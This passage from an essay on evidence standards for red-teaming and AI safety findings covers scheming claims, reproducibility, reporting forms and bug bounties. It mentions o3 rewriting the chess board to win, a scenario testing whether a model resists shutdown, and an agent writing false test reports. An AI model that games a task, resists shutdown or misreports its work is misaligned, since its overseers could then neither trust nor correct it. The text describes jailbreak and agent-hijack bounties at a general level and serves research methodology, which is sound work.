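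Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should accept weaker evidence for it. They answer that letting the stakes influence how researchers assess evidence encourages confirmation bias. The decision rule above accounts for both concerns. High stakes raise V and so lower the threshold for starting a study, but they don't raise q. An investigator can reasonably spend two weeks studying a catastrophic behaviour that has a 5% chance of being real, provided they report that chance as 5%.

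A measured rate can also mislead if the definition of a hit is too broad. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues think the claim of hacking is justified for o3, but they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when the model may just have played badly.

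One suggested control for scenarios that give a model conflicting instructions is to tell the model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as it wavers over shutting down, the conflicting instructions, rather than a wish to survive, may explain the result.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
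| One complete transcript, checked against the log | The model did this at least once under these conditions | How often it happens, and why |
| Fresh trials of the same prompt | The occurrence rate for that prompt and those settings | Whether other wordings produce it |
| A higher rate than in a control condition | The factor that changed affects the behaviour | Whether the model has a goal or intention |
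| Similar rates across variants and a rebuilt scenario | The behaviour belongs to a type of situation | How often users meet that situation |
| A random sample of real sessions | How often the behaviour happens in use | What causes it |

Summerfield and colleagues concede that adding every control could delay a paper until the models it tests are out of date. They think early release is sometimes justified, but that the field has prioritized speed too much. A tester with an urgent finding can publish the transcript and the counts so far, and make only the claim in the first row.

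### What another team needs

A second team can't repeat the work from a description of the behaviour and one good example. For the bug-fixing agent, it would need the following.

| Item | What the report should contain |
| --- | --- |
| Target model | Exact name and version, access route (API, app or another company's product), and any known filters around the model |
| Dates | When each trial ran, including the discovery run |
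| Settings | Temperature and other sampling parameters, reasoning level, reply limit and number of turns |
| Prompts | System prompt, user messages, tool descriptions and project files, word for word |
| Trials | Every transcript, including misses, errors and interrupted runs, with request identifiers |
| Judge | Model and version, full instructions, and the score that counts as a hit |
| Plan | The stopping rule, when the investigator fixed it, and how many prompts and findings they tested |

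The filters can change what the second team is testing. In a 2024 contest at the hacking conference DEF CON, participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers discovered, while processing reports, that they had set up OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Participants couldn't see this, so anyone who rebuilt the system from what participants were told might have tested a safer one.

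Dates help a second team recognise when the provider has changed something. Midway through a project, Noumi and colleagues found that a model was refusing to write test prompts it had written the week before, even with the same code, because the provider's safety classifier had changed. They now recommend running a fixed set of check prompts at the start of every campaign and recording which version of the provider's usage policy was in force.

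Keeping a record of the attempts that didn't produce a flaw prevents selective reporting. The DEF CON organisers logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't make a flaw look common by submitting only the outputs that showed it. Spot checks found several reports in which the participant's argument didn't match the data.

Publishing every prompt isn't always safe, since attackers can use a working jailbreak. The investigator can give the developer the full record and publish the counts, the settings, the judge's instructions and a redacted prompt. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic, but only someone with the full record could repeat the trials.

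### Identical transcripts and stable conclusions

Even with the full record, a second team probably won't get the same transcripts. Two customers told Noumi and colleagues that repeated security scans gave different numbers of findings, although neither the code nor the model had changed. Noumi and colleagues attribute this to sampling. If a run contains L sampled decisions, and each has at most probability κ of coming out the same way in a second run, the chance that two runs match throughout is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and 500 decisions, that limit is about 0.7%.

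They recommend reducing the number of sampled decisions, for example by sorting files with fixed rules instead of a model, and treat lowering the temperature as secondary. The formula doesn't support that ranking. Either halving the number of decisions or halving the chance that each decision differs, from 1% to 0.5%, raises the limit to about 8%. Fixed rules have a separate advantage for a security scanner because they remove those decisions from the sampler entirely. But a red-teamer who replaced the target model's own decisions with rules would no longer be testing the same agent.

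Noumi and colleagues consider stable findings a more realistic aim. They measure stability by dividing the number of findings two runs share by the number that appear in either. If one scan finds problems A, B, C and D and another finds B, C, D and E, they agree on three of five, or 60%. They also keep a transcript that an auditor can replay exactly to check what happened in that run.

Two runs of a search can have low agreement even when every finding is real. If the search detects each real problem half the time, about a quarter of the problems will turn up in both runs and about three quarters in at least one, so only about a third of the findings will appear in both.

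For a single finding, the occurrence rate is the conclusion to compare. One team might see six false test reports in 30 trials and another nine, with no two transcripts alike. Both rates are far above the 2% that judge errors would produce, so the teams would agree that the behaviour is real.

### What reporting schemes and bounties require

An investigator who reports a finding to a developer has to fit it into that developer's form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, mostly as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026, and built their own. The table shows a selection.

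| Form | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | All flaws, hazards and incidents | 6 | 17–30 |

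People who find flaws told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while developers wanted more detail, such as the model's version and the access route. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. FLARE-AI can send one report to several organisations, and it makes the steps to reproduce a flaw and any statistical validation optional. A tester can therefore use it to report an urgent finding before confirming it, but the recipient may have to do the confirmation runs.

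Schemes that pay for findings have to decide whether a single success is enough. At DEF CON, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the most common reason for rejection was giving one example of a known type of failure instead of evidence of a systematic flaw. On the first day, the organisers began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, so the organisers stopped the $50 payments at the end of that day. McGregor and colleagues still think the small payments were useful. One security engineer began with single prompts, learned to demonstrate general failures, and left with $2,350.

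OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, offered ten prizes of $50,000. According to an archived copy of the rules (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*), each team could submit up to five findings, with a structured file for each and one written account of its methods. Judges scored every finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. For reproducibility, a finding that needed manual tweaking scored 1, a fully scripted and deterministic run scored 5, and an automatic demonstration across variations scored 10.

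No level on that scale mentions an occurrence rate or requires teams to report failed trials. With open weights, a team could fix the random seed and reproduce one lucky transcript almost at will, which fits the description of a 5 but is evidence of a single event. The judges would learn much more from a script that ran 50 different seeds and reported ten hits. Duplicates of known flaws also earned no novelty points, so a team had little reason to confirm anyone else's finding.

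OpenAI (2026) set a minimum reproduction rate when it launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March. Attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. For other harmful actions by an agent, the report must indicate "plausible and material harm". Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds. SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible issues.

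The announcement doesn't specify how many trials should be used to measure the 50% success rate. In ten trials, an attack with a true rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one with a true rate of exactly 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. Nine successes in ten would be convincing evidence that the true rate is above 50%, since the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval is about 60%.

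A 50% minimum also spares OpenAI from checking many weak reports, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time would still hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read it. OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories, case by case, if they have a direct path to user harm and a specific fix, so a report of an attack that succeeds less than half the time should state both, along with its success rate.

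Some programmes restrict what the investigator can publish. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of its biology questions. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, reply and finding. Secrecy is easy to defend for prompts that might help someone make a biological weapon, but under this agreement only OpenAI can arrange for another team to repeat the work.
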